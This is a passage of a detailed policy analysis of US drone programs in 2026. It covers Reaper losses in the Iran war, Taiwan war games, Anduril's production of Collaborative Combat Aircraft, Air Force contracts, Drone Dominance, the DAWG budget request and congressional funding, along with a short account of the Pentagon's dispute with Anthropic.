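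Beynon (2026) reports in *Iran strike was Pentagon's 1st use of 1-way drones, CENTCOM says* that LUCAS reached combat only about three months after its first notable field test. This is a good counterexample to the idea that the Pentagon is always slow. But Central Command has not disclosed how many of the drones it launched, and there is no public count of hits. American engineers also have only a few months of combat results to learn from, compared with four years for Russian engineers.

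The Reaper has a much longer combat record, and the war showed both its value and its weakness. General Wilsbach said in May that Reapers carried out far more strikes on ground targets in Iran than any other aircraft (Aviation Today, 2026). He also called the Reaper the war's "most valuable player", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028*.

Iran shot down many of them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by early October. Its count of 45 Reapers dates from August, and three US officials gave that figure as a minimum, so the true number is probably higher by now.

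The size of the remaining fleet is harder to establish because the published figures come from different dates and do not all count the same aircraft.

| Date | Reapers | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of September 2025 | 182 | Air Force: 158 active, 24 in the Air National Guard | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 2027 budget documents | 165 | Air Force inventory | TWZ |
| Mid-May 2026 | About 135 | Air Force, after 24 losses to Iran | Aviation Today |

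TWZ contrasts the figure of 165 in the budget documents with the 135 that Lieutenant General David Tabor gave Congress on 13 May. His testimony is the clearest American evidence for Russian outlets' November reports that the fleet had shrunk. RT cited a US budget request but did not name the document or give a number.

The Reaper fleet began shrinking well before the war with Iran. Stassis (2026), in *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest*, reports that the fleet had fallen by more than half since fiscal 2022, so it once had more than 270 aircraft. By the end of September 2025 it was down to 182, which means that at least about two thirds of the decline had happened by then. The Air Force had been retiring Reapers, and the Houthis in Yemen had destroyed at least a dozen, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper*.

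If Iran destroyed another 21 Reapers between May and August, and all of them belonged to the Air Force, the service's fleet would have dropped to about 114 unless it replaced them. The Air Force has been trying to buy back older Reapers. The production line has closed, and Stassis reports that General Atomics would need two to three years to restart it. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants a larger fleet by 2028, which would be difficult to achieve with newly built Reapers.

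Tabor said in May that the fleet had still met every combat requirement. But by September, Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi was saying that the Air Force was losing Reapers "at a rate that is concerning to us" (Easley, 2026, *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper*). The service now wants a cheaper successor sooner, but Niemi told reporters he could not buy one today, according to Breaking Defense.

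The losses do not mean that the Reaper failed. Because it carries no crew, commanders sent it where they would have hesitated to send a crewed aircraft. But a slow propeller drone would probably do worse against China, which has far more modern air defenses than Iran. The United States leads in this class partly because of a shrinking fleet that would be of limited use in the war that most worries the Pentagon.

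### China's lack of combat experience

None of China's newest combat drones has a known combat record, so they may have problems with jamming, maintenance or confused operators that China has not yet discovered. The Geran's history suggests that some of these problems would appear only in a war.

The aircraft could still work well in combat, as some weapons do the first time they are used. The American CCAs have never been in combat either, so neither country has a direct advantage in experience with this class. But the United States has many more people who have operated armed drones under fire, and some of what they know about damaged links, weapons and repairs should carry over to CCAs.

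China also gets some combat experience indirectly. Foreign air forces have used its older armed drones in Libya and Yemen. Chinese suppliers have sold Russia new antennas for the Geran as Ukrainian jamming improved, so they have probably learned a good deal about what works. These lessons are useful for cheap attack drones and electronics, but they would do less to prepare a Chinese pilot to direct a stealthy jet in a fight with F-22s.

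### War games over Taiwan

Nobody has fought a war with these aircraft, so military planners use war games to estimate what difference they would make. A war game can show how much a gap would matter, but not whether the gap exists, because its designers decide how many drones each side has before anyone plays. Suppose two teams play the same invasion twice, first with 50 Chinese unmanned fighters and then with 500, and the American side loses 40 more aircraft the second time. Those 40 losses would be an estimate of the effect of the extra 450 fighters.

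In 2020 the US Air Force ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set about ten years in the future. The American side had a force that did not yet exist, including cheap drones that acted as a network of sensors over the strait and uncrewed jets that flew with fighters. It had done badly in earlier games, but this time it held off the invasion, with heavy losses. The result suggests that such drones could matter a great deal, but the force also had other new weapons, so the game could not show how much of the improvement came from the drones.

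The Mitchell Institute, an American air power research group, ran a war game about CCAs in 2023. Three teams of military and industry experts planned air operations against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2030, using imaginary CCAs of different types and prices. The teams often sent the drones in ahead of crewed aircraft, as decoys, jammers, sensors and missile carriers, to disrupt China's defenses and make it use up its missiles. They generally preferred larger numbers of cheaper CCAs to a few sophisticated ones.

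That supports the American decision to buy cheap CCAs instead of something like the GJ-11. However, the institute takes money from aerospace companies, and its game was designed to find good uses for CCAs, which made a favorable result likely. *Swarms over the Strait*, a 2024 study from the Center for a New American Security, reached a related conclusion about cheaper drones, that the United States needs affordable ones with enough range for the Pacific.

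CSIS ran the best-known public series of games and published the results in 2023 as *The First Battle of the Next War*. It played an invasion set in 2026 about 24 times, changing the assumptions between rounds. China failed to conquer Taiwan in most of them, but the United States usually lost hundreds of aircraft, about 90% of them on the ground. Drones played only a small part, but the losses matter for CCAs because a drone that needs a runway is as vulnerable to a missile as the fighter parked next to it. The Air Force hopes to reduce this danger by spreading its aircraft across many bases.

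The New York Times' editorial board described the classified "Overmatch" briefing in December 2025, in a series called *Overmatched*, four months before the newspaper's reporters published the April 2026 report. According to DroneXL, a drone news site that summarised the editorial, Pentagon officials have given the briefing to several administrations, and it describes the United States consistently failing to beat China in war games. The editorial blamed American reliance on expensive, vulnerable weapons while adversaries field cheaper ones.

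The public account does not include the scenarios, the number of games or each side's drones. Its conclusion also covers the whole military, including ships, satellites and computer networks, so it does not separately confirm that China leads in combat drones. The CSIS games went better for the United States, possibly because the Pentagon's designers knew about Chinese weapons that CSIS did not know about, or because they tested harder scenarios to expose American weaknesses.

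The editorial cites a 2021 warning by Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, that China had a jammer for every American communication link. If that is roughly true, a war game in which fighter pilots can always reach their drones will overstate how useful CCAs would be in a real war.

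## How the Pentagon pressed US companies to move faster

The Pentagon pressed companies to move faster with competitions, contracts, threats and the promise of far more money. In coverage of the April 2026 report, the main example of American industry speeding up after the Beijing parade is Anduril's early start on producing Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Ohio. This is weak evidence that the parade changed much, because Anduril had planned the factory before the parade and had good commercial reasons to start early.

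### Anduril's early start

When Anduril announced its Arsenal-1 factory in January 2025, it said production would begin there in July 2026. It began building the YFQ-44A there on 23 March 2026, more than three months early. Anduril's milestones in February were test flights, although some coverage says production started that month. The aircraft flew with a missile attached and switched in mid-air between Shield AI's software and Anduril's own, according to Defense One's *Anduril*. In the same article, published in March, Anduril senior vice president Jason Levin said production was still a few days away.

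Defense News reports that the first Ohio-built aircraft left the assembly line on 27 July, 18 weeks after production began. If Anduril had started on 1 July and worked at the same pace, it would have finished that aircraft in early November.

Anduril may have moved the YFQ-44A earlier in its production schedule partly because of China's parade. The company said in January 2026, four months after the parade, that the aircraft would be the factory's first product.

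The contest for the production order is a better explanation. In March Anduril had a development contract but no production contract. The Air Force had said it would decide on production during fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, and a company with a working production line would look like a safer choice. General Atomics had the same incentive and behaved the same way, saying when it won its own contract in June that manufacturing was "already well underway". That month, Mark Shushnar of Anduril said the company had been refining its production system for two years, which means it began in 2024.

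Starting early was also fairly easy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril's New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026) describes a sparse hall with 22 workstations, no robots and about 30 workers, whom Anduril had trained in California. Anduril had already built some YFQ-44As at its existing sites, so it was partly relocating production. The jet is simple for a military aircraft, and Anduril says 94% of the aircraft's components are commercially available. The company had also chosen the July date itself and may have left room to beat it.

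The Pentagon's pressure probably affected the pace of development, mostly through a competition that the Air Force had set up in 2024. No published document shows that Anduril changed its schedule after September 2025 because the Pentagon asked it to.

### How long the Ohio line would need

Anduril initially aims to build about 50 aircraft a year and hopes to reach 150 later by hiring more workers and adding shifts. Defense News gives 150 as the line's capacity, but in March that was still a long-term hope.

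| Aircraft to build | At 50 a year | At 150 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3 years | 1 year |
| 500 | 10 years | 3 years 4 months |

The 22 workstations allow a rough check on these rates. If each aircraft takes 18 weeks, building 50 a year means having about 17 on the line at once, which would fit. Building 150 a year means having about 52, so Anduril would have to add stations or cut the build time to under eight weeks. Extra shifts might be enough, because running the line day and night roughly triples its weekly working hours, and workers usually get faster with practice. So 50 a year looks well within reach, while 150 is plausible but unproven.

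The factory is much larger than the CCA line. Anduril also plans to make cruise missiles, a smaller drone called Roadrunner and a classified product there, and says it will employ 4,000 people within a decade. In March it expected to have 250 by the end of the year. The movable workstations let it shift people and space to the products that are selling, so a large missile order could either pay for a bigger workforce or draw workers away from CCAs.

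### The June contracts

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force gave General Atomics and Anduril contracts to finish developing and start producing their aircraft. The contracts cover the first three production batches. The Air Force wants at least 150 aircraft from the two companies combined by the end of the decade. It said it had awarded the contracts four months ahead of schedule, which roughly fits its earlier public promise to decide by the end of September.

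The way the Air Force ran the award put more pressure on the companies than the date did. It invited all five original bidders, including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Boeing, to compete again instead of simply extending the 2024 prototype contracts, then chose the two companies that held those contracts. It has not said how it will divide the aircraft between them. Colonel Helfrich, who oversees the program, told reporters that the split would depend partly on how well each company delivers "capability at speed and scale", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A company that falls behind could therefore lose aircraft to a rival whose production line is already running.

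Keeping two suppliers raises some costs, since the Air Force will need two sets of spare parts and two kinds of training. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*, argues that it also lowers the risk in a program that is still high-risk. In the spring, for example, the crash stopped YFQ-42A flights for about six weeks, but Anduril's aircraft kept flying.

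The Air Force is putting similar pressure on the companies that write the mission autonomy software. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives crews a combat capability they find useful, so even the winner of the 2027 software contest will have a reason to improve its product. But those judging its usefulness will need fair and consistent standards, or the companies will dispute their fees.

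When he announced the contracts, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the country was moving fast to "stay ahead of the pacing challenge", the Pentagon's usual term for China. His wording doesn't fit well with the conclusion that the American program was already behind. Meink may have been using a stock phrase, but it is another sign that the Pentagon had no agreed account of the gap.

### From 100 aircraft to 500

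The planned number of CCAs has risen several times since the parade.

| When officials said it | Target |
|---|---|
| Before 2026 | About 100 by 2029 |
| 17 March 2026 | Under review; possibly more than 100 |
| 29 April 2026 | More than 150 before fiscal 2031 |
| 17 June 2026 | At least 150 by the end of the decade |
| 14 September 2026 | At least 500 in service by 2032 |

The March entry comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’* and the April one from Army Recognition (2026). Trevithick (2026) points out in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* that the September target was clearly higher than the plans the Air Force had announced shortly before.

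These changes are better evidence of growing urgency than Anduril's early start, because the Air Force controls its own targets. But they don't show that the parade was the cause. The Air Force already wanted about 1,000 CCAs in the long run, so the September target moves an existing goal to an earlier date.

American factories could probably meet the target. If "by 2032" means by the start of that year, the two companies have just under five and a half years from August 2026 and must deliver an average of about 92 aircraft a year. Anduril could do that alone if it built 50 a year until autumn 2029 and 150 a year after that, and General Atomics will also be building CCAs.

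Money is the tighter limit. The 2027 request would buy only around 40 aircraft, and at that rate it would take more than 12 years to buy 500. To order them all in five annual budgets, the Air Force would have to buy 100 a year, which would cost about $2.5 billion annually at $25 million each. The Air Force intends to buy 500, but the contracts so far cover only the first three lots. It also wants 500 cheaper drones to succeed the Reaper by 2032, according to DefenseScoop, and nearly 28,000 low-cost cruise missiles over five years. Both will compete with CCAs for money.

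### Drone Dominance and its fly-offs

The Pentagon puts a simpler kind of pressure on companies through Drone Dominance, its program for small attack drones. It announces how many drones it will buy and at what price, then makes companies compete in front of the troops who would use them. The program began before the parade, with an executive order on drones that President Trump signed in June 2025 and a memorandum that Hegseth issued in July to put the order into effect.

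Travis Metz, the program manager, described the first competition to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March. The Pentagon invited 25 companies to Fort Benning in Georgia, where about 100 soldiers, marines and special operators flew the drones for two weeks. In one test, the operator had to fly a drone 10 km and hit a target in a forest. The operators scored how well each drone performed its missions and, separately, whether they would take it to war. The Pentagon placed orders based on those scores instead of a long list of written requirements.

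The Pentagon planned three more rounds, six months apart, with larger orders, lower prices and harder tests. For the second round, in August, Metz planned to have the Pentagon's counter-drone task force try to bring the drones down. Companies also had to start building drones that don't need constant steering by a pilot, which helps when an enemy jams the controls. Under a December 2025 plan, the Army would buy about 340,000 drones over two years for $1 billion, or just under $3,000 each.

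Announcing orders in advance helps defense start-ups get through what they call the valley of death, the period between a working prototype and the first large order. Many run out of money then because investors can't tell whether the military will ever buy anything. A company that knows the Pentagon will order tens of thousands of drones at a stated price can borrow money, rent a factory and buy parts before it wins an order.

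Metz told the senators that the winners would receive orders for 30,000 drones and deliver them over the next five months. By late August, nearly six months later, they had delivered 45% of that number and 60% of the smaller number the Pentagon had actually ordered. Component shortages probably caused much of the delay. At the March hearing, Senator Jack Reed had asked whether the Pentagon was building real industrial capacity or creating demand that would outstrip supply. The first round seems to have done some of both. The Pentagon still planned a much larger order after the second round.

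Senator Jeanne Shaheen thought the whole schedule was too slow. She had just visited Ukraine, where people described improving their drones every two weeks, and she did not see how the United States could compete if it held competitions every six months. Metz answered that the program had invited the best Ukrainian companies and wanted them to move their main manufacturing to the United States. West said the six-month interval might shrink. A company can change its drone between competitions, so Shaheen's comparison is a little unfair, but until its drones reach a battlefield, the company will learn much less from each change than a Ukrainian company does.

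### Fixed prices, new firms and shareholder payouts

The Pentagon has also tried to make companies bear the loss when a project goes wrong. Under a traditional cost-plus contract, the government repays a company's costs and adds a fee, so a delay costs the taxpayer more than it costs the company. A company with a fixed-price contract keeps what it saves and pays for any overrun. Emil Michael told a House subcommittee in May that the Pentagon had signed fixed-price contracts with five new companies for low-cost munitions, according to New Kerala.

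Fixed prices work best for products a company already knows how to make. Boeing agreed to develop the KC-46 tanker largely at a fixed price and has lost more than $7 billion on it, and the Air Force received its tankers years late and with faults. A start-up could not survive a loss a hundredth of that size. Michael was talking about cheap munitions, which are less risky than a new jet.

This approach also relies on new companies. According to West, 23 of the 25 Drone Dominance finalists were new entrants or start-ups. In October the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, said the Army was giving outside developers more access to its test ranges, which small companies need because few own land where they can fly armed drones. Oliverio reports that Hegseth told officials at the same event, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away."

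The administration has been tougher on established contractors. In January 2026 Trump signed an executive order against companies that deliver late while paying dividends or buying back their own shares. It directed Hegseth to identify these companies and demand plans for improvement, and it called for future contracts to tie executives' bonuses to delivery. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense policy bill would go further. Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) describes the bill's provision as a ban on dividends and buybacks. According to a summary from the committee, however, contractors would have to submit a plan to invest in more production capacity, and only those that did not would face limits on payouts.

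These threats probably did little to speed up CCAs. Anduril and General Atomics were private when Trump signed the order, so neither needed dividends to please stock market investors. The order is more likely to affect large listed contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which lost the Increment 1 airframe contest.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon also pressed Anthropic, an AI company, to let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the military used Claude on classified networks. The company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, saying current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use but argued that a supplier should not decide what the military may lawfully do.

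On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. After the two rulings, Anthropic could work with other agencies but remained excluded from Pentagon contracts while the case continued.

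The dispute had no direct effect on CCAs, whose mission software comes from other companies. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, some future suppliers will accept the Pentagon's terms more readily, while others may decide that military work is not worth the risk.

### Where $54.6 billion would go

When the April 2026 report appeared, the administration was asking for more than $13 billion for autonomous systems. Nine days later, the Pentagon released the details of its 2027 budget request, which included about $75 billion for drones and defenses against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Of that, $54.6 billion was for DAWG, about 240 times the $225.9 million it had received for 2026.

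Part of the increase comes from a change in bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance. So the Pentagon would have spent some of this money through other offices anyway. Oliverio breaks down $53.6 billion of the request, all but $1 billion of DAWG's total.

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
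| Defending against unmanned systems | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack ("contested logistics") | 13.5 |
| Software that lets unmanned systems work together | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Less than a third of this money would buy drones. CCAs have their own line in the budget, and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the request for them at $2.58 billion, including development. CCAs, the aircraft that the April conclusion most plausibly concerned, would therefore receive about a twentieth as much as DAWG. The wars in Ukraine and Iran, where cheap drones did so much damage, explain this division of money better than a plan mainly to close a gap in combat aircraft would.

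The Pentagon had announced a similar program, Replicator, in 2023, two years before the parade. Its aim was to counter China by fielding large numbers of cheap, expendable drones. By 2025 Replicator was struggling, without steady funding or a permanent home, and the Pentagon folded it into DAWG late that year, according to Defense One (2026).

### What Congress has done with the request

Congress has been willing to fund CCAs but reluctant to fund DAWG at anything near the scale the Pentagon wants. The Pentagon requested only $1 billion for DAWG through the regular annual budget and the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Jules Hurst, then the acting Pentagon comptroller, said reconciliation suited one-time increases and gave the department more flexibility over when to commit the money.

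The policy bills from the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee supported the $1 billion, as did the House Appropriations Committee's spending bill. These bills would not normally carry the reconciliation money, so its absence is weak evidence that lawmakers opposed it. But Congress had passed neither a policy bill nor a spending bill by 3 September, and DAWG's director said that month that he didn't know whether the nearly $54 billion would come. He warned that a lapse in funding could kill the group's momentum, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026).

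In mid-October Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion. Oliverio treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion in the budget request, but the Congressional Research Service lists the $53.6 billion as reconciliation money. The two figures almost certainly describe the same request, so adding them would count it twice.

Senate appropriators have offered much less. Their bill would give DAWG an additional $3 billion in ordinary funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. If that comes on top of the original $1 billion, DAWG would get about 7% of what the Pentagon asked for, which is still about 18 times the group's 2026 budget.

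The committee objects more to the method than to the purpose. Its Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027 argues that companies build factories when they expect steady orders, and that one large payment doesn't create that expectation. The committee also found that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous year's reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. When Congress misses its budget deadline, the stopgap laws that keep ordinary programs running do not extend reconciliation money.

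This strong argument also applies to Drone Dominance, the Pentagon's own best idea. The program tells companies what the Pentagon will buy over the next 18 months, but a company deciding whether to build a motor factory needs to know the Pentagon's buying plans for the next ten years.

Other lawmakers object to the size of the budget or to the lack of oversight. Betty McCollum, the senior Democrat on the House defense spending panel, called the total defense bill an "unprecedented sum" that came at the expense of education and other needs, according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026). The Senate policy bill would restrict DAWG's funds and Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon submits reports that earlier laws required.

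CCAs have had a much easier time.

| Bill | CCA funding, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Pentagon request | 2.58 |
| House policy bill | 2.44 |
| Senate Armed Services Committee policy bill | 2.58 |
| House Appropriations Committee spending bill | 2.54 |

Every figure is within 6% of the request. Although lawmakers disagree about much of this budget, they almost entirely agree on starting to buy CCAs.

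### What critics say about the rush

Critics worry most about waste. An office that had $225.9 million in one year would struggle to spend $54.6 billion well in the next, and the Replicator drone program stalled despite high-level backing. The Pentagon also failed every department-wide audit from the first, in 2018, through 2025. Hegseth has promised senators that it will pass one by 2028 and will know "where every taxpayer dollar goes and why", but the Pentagon would have to commit much of the drone money before then.

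The opposite complaint about CCAs is that they are arriving too slowly and cost too much. Two critics cited by Asia Times, Allen and Goldston, argue that the Air Force will not have a meaningful number until September 2029, perhaps too late to deter an invasion of Taiwan. They also say the target price has risen from $3 million to between $25 million and $30 million, as the Air Force added features that defeat the purpose of a cheap aircraft. A $3 million jet would presumably carry less and survive less often, so the two prices are for different products. The criticism still has some force, because commanders will be more reluctant to risk a $25 million aircraft than a $3 million one.

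Another objection is that the Air Force ordered both designs before either had fired a missile. Helfrich answered that the aircraft were mature enough for full-scale manufacturing, and that the April crash had played no part in the decision to use two companies. Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, who commands the Air Force's operational test center, told Defense News that testers now collect data well before the normal process would allow, during exercises that ordinary crews run.

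The order is also less risky than it sounds. Shushnar said the first production aircraft from Anduril would support further testing before going to combat units, so the Air Force can find faults in a small number of aircraft and correct later lots. Whether it does will depend on how long it is willing to wait when a test goes badly. Senator Joni Ernst said in May that the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons "probably lag behind" its budget for them, according to Army Times (2026).

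Critics are also right that many of the companies are unproven. Anduril was founded in 2017 and has never built jets in large numbers, and only three of the 11 companies in the first Drone Dominance round delivered their orders in full by late August. The Pentagon responds that it starts with small orders and gives larger ones to the companies that perform. This is reasonable for quadcopters, because a late batch does little harm and other companies can take over the order. But CCAs have only two suppliers, and if Anduril cannot increase production from 50 aircraft a year to 150, the Air Force will depend heavily on General Atomics to reach 500.
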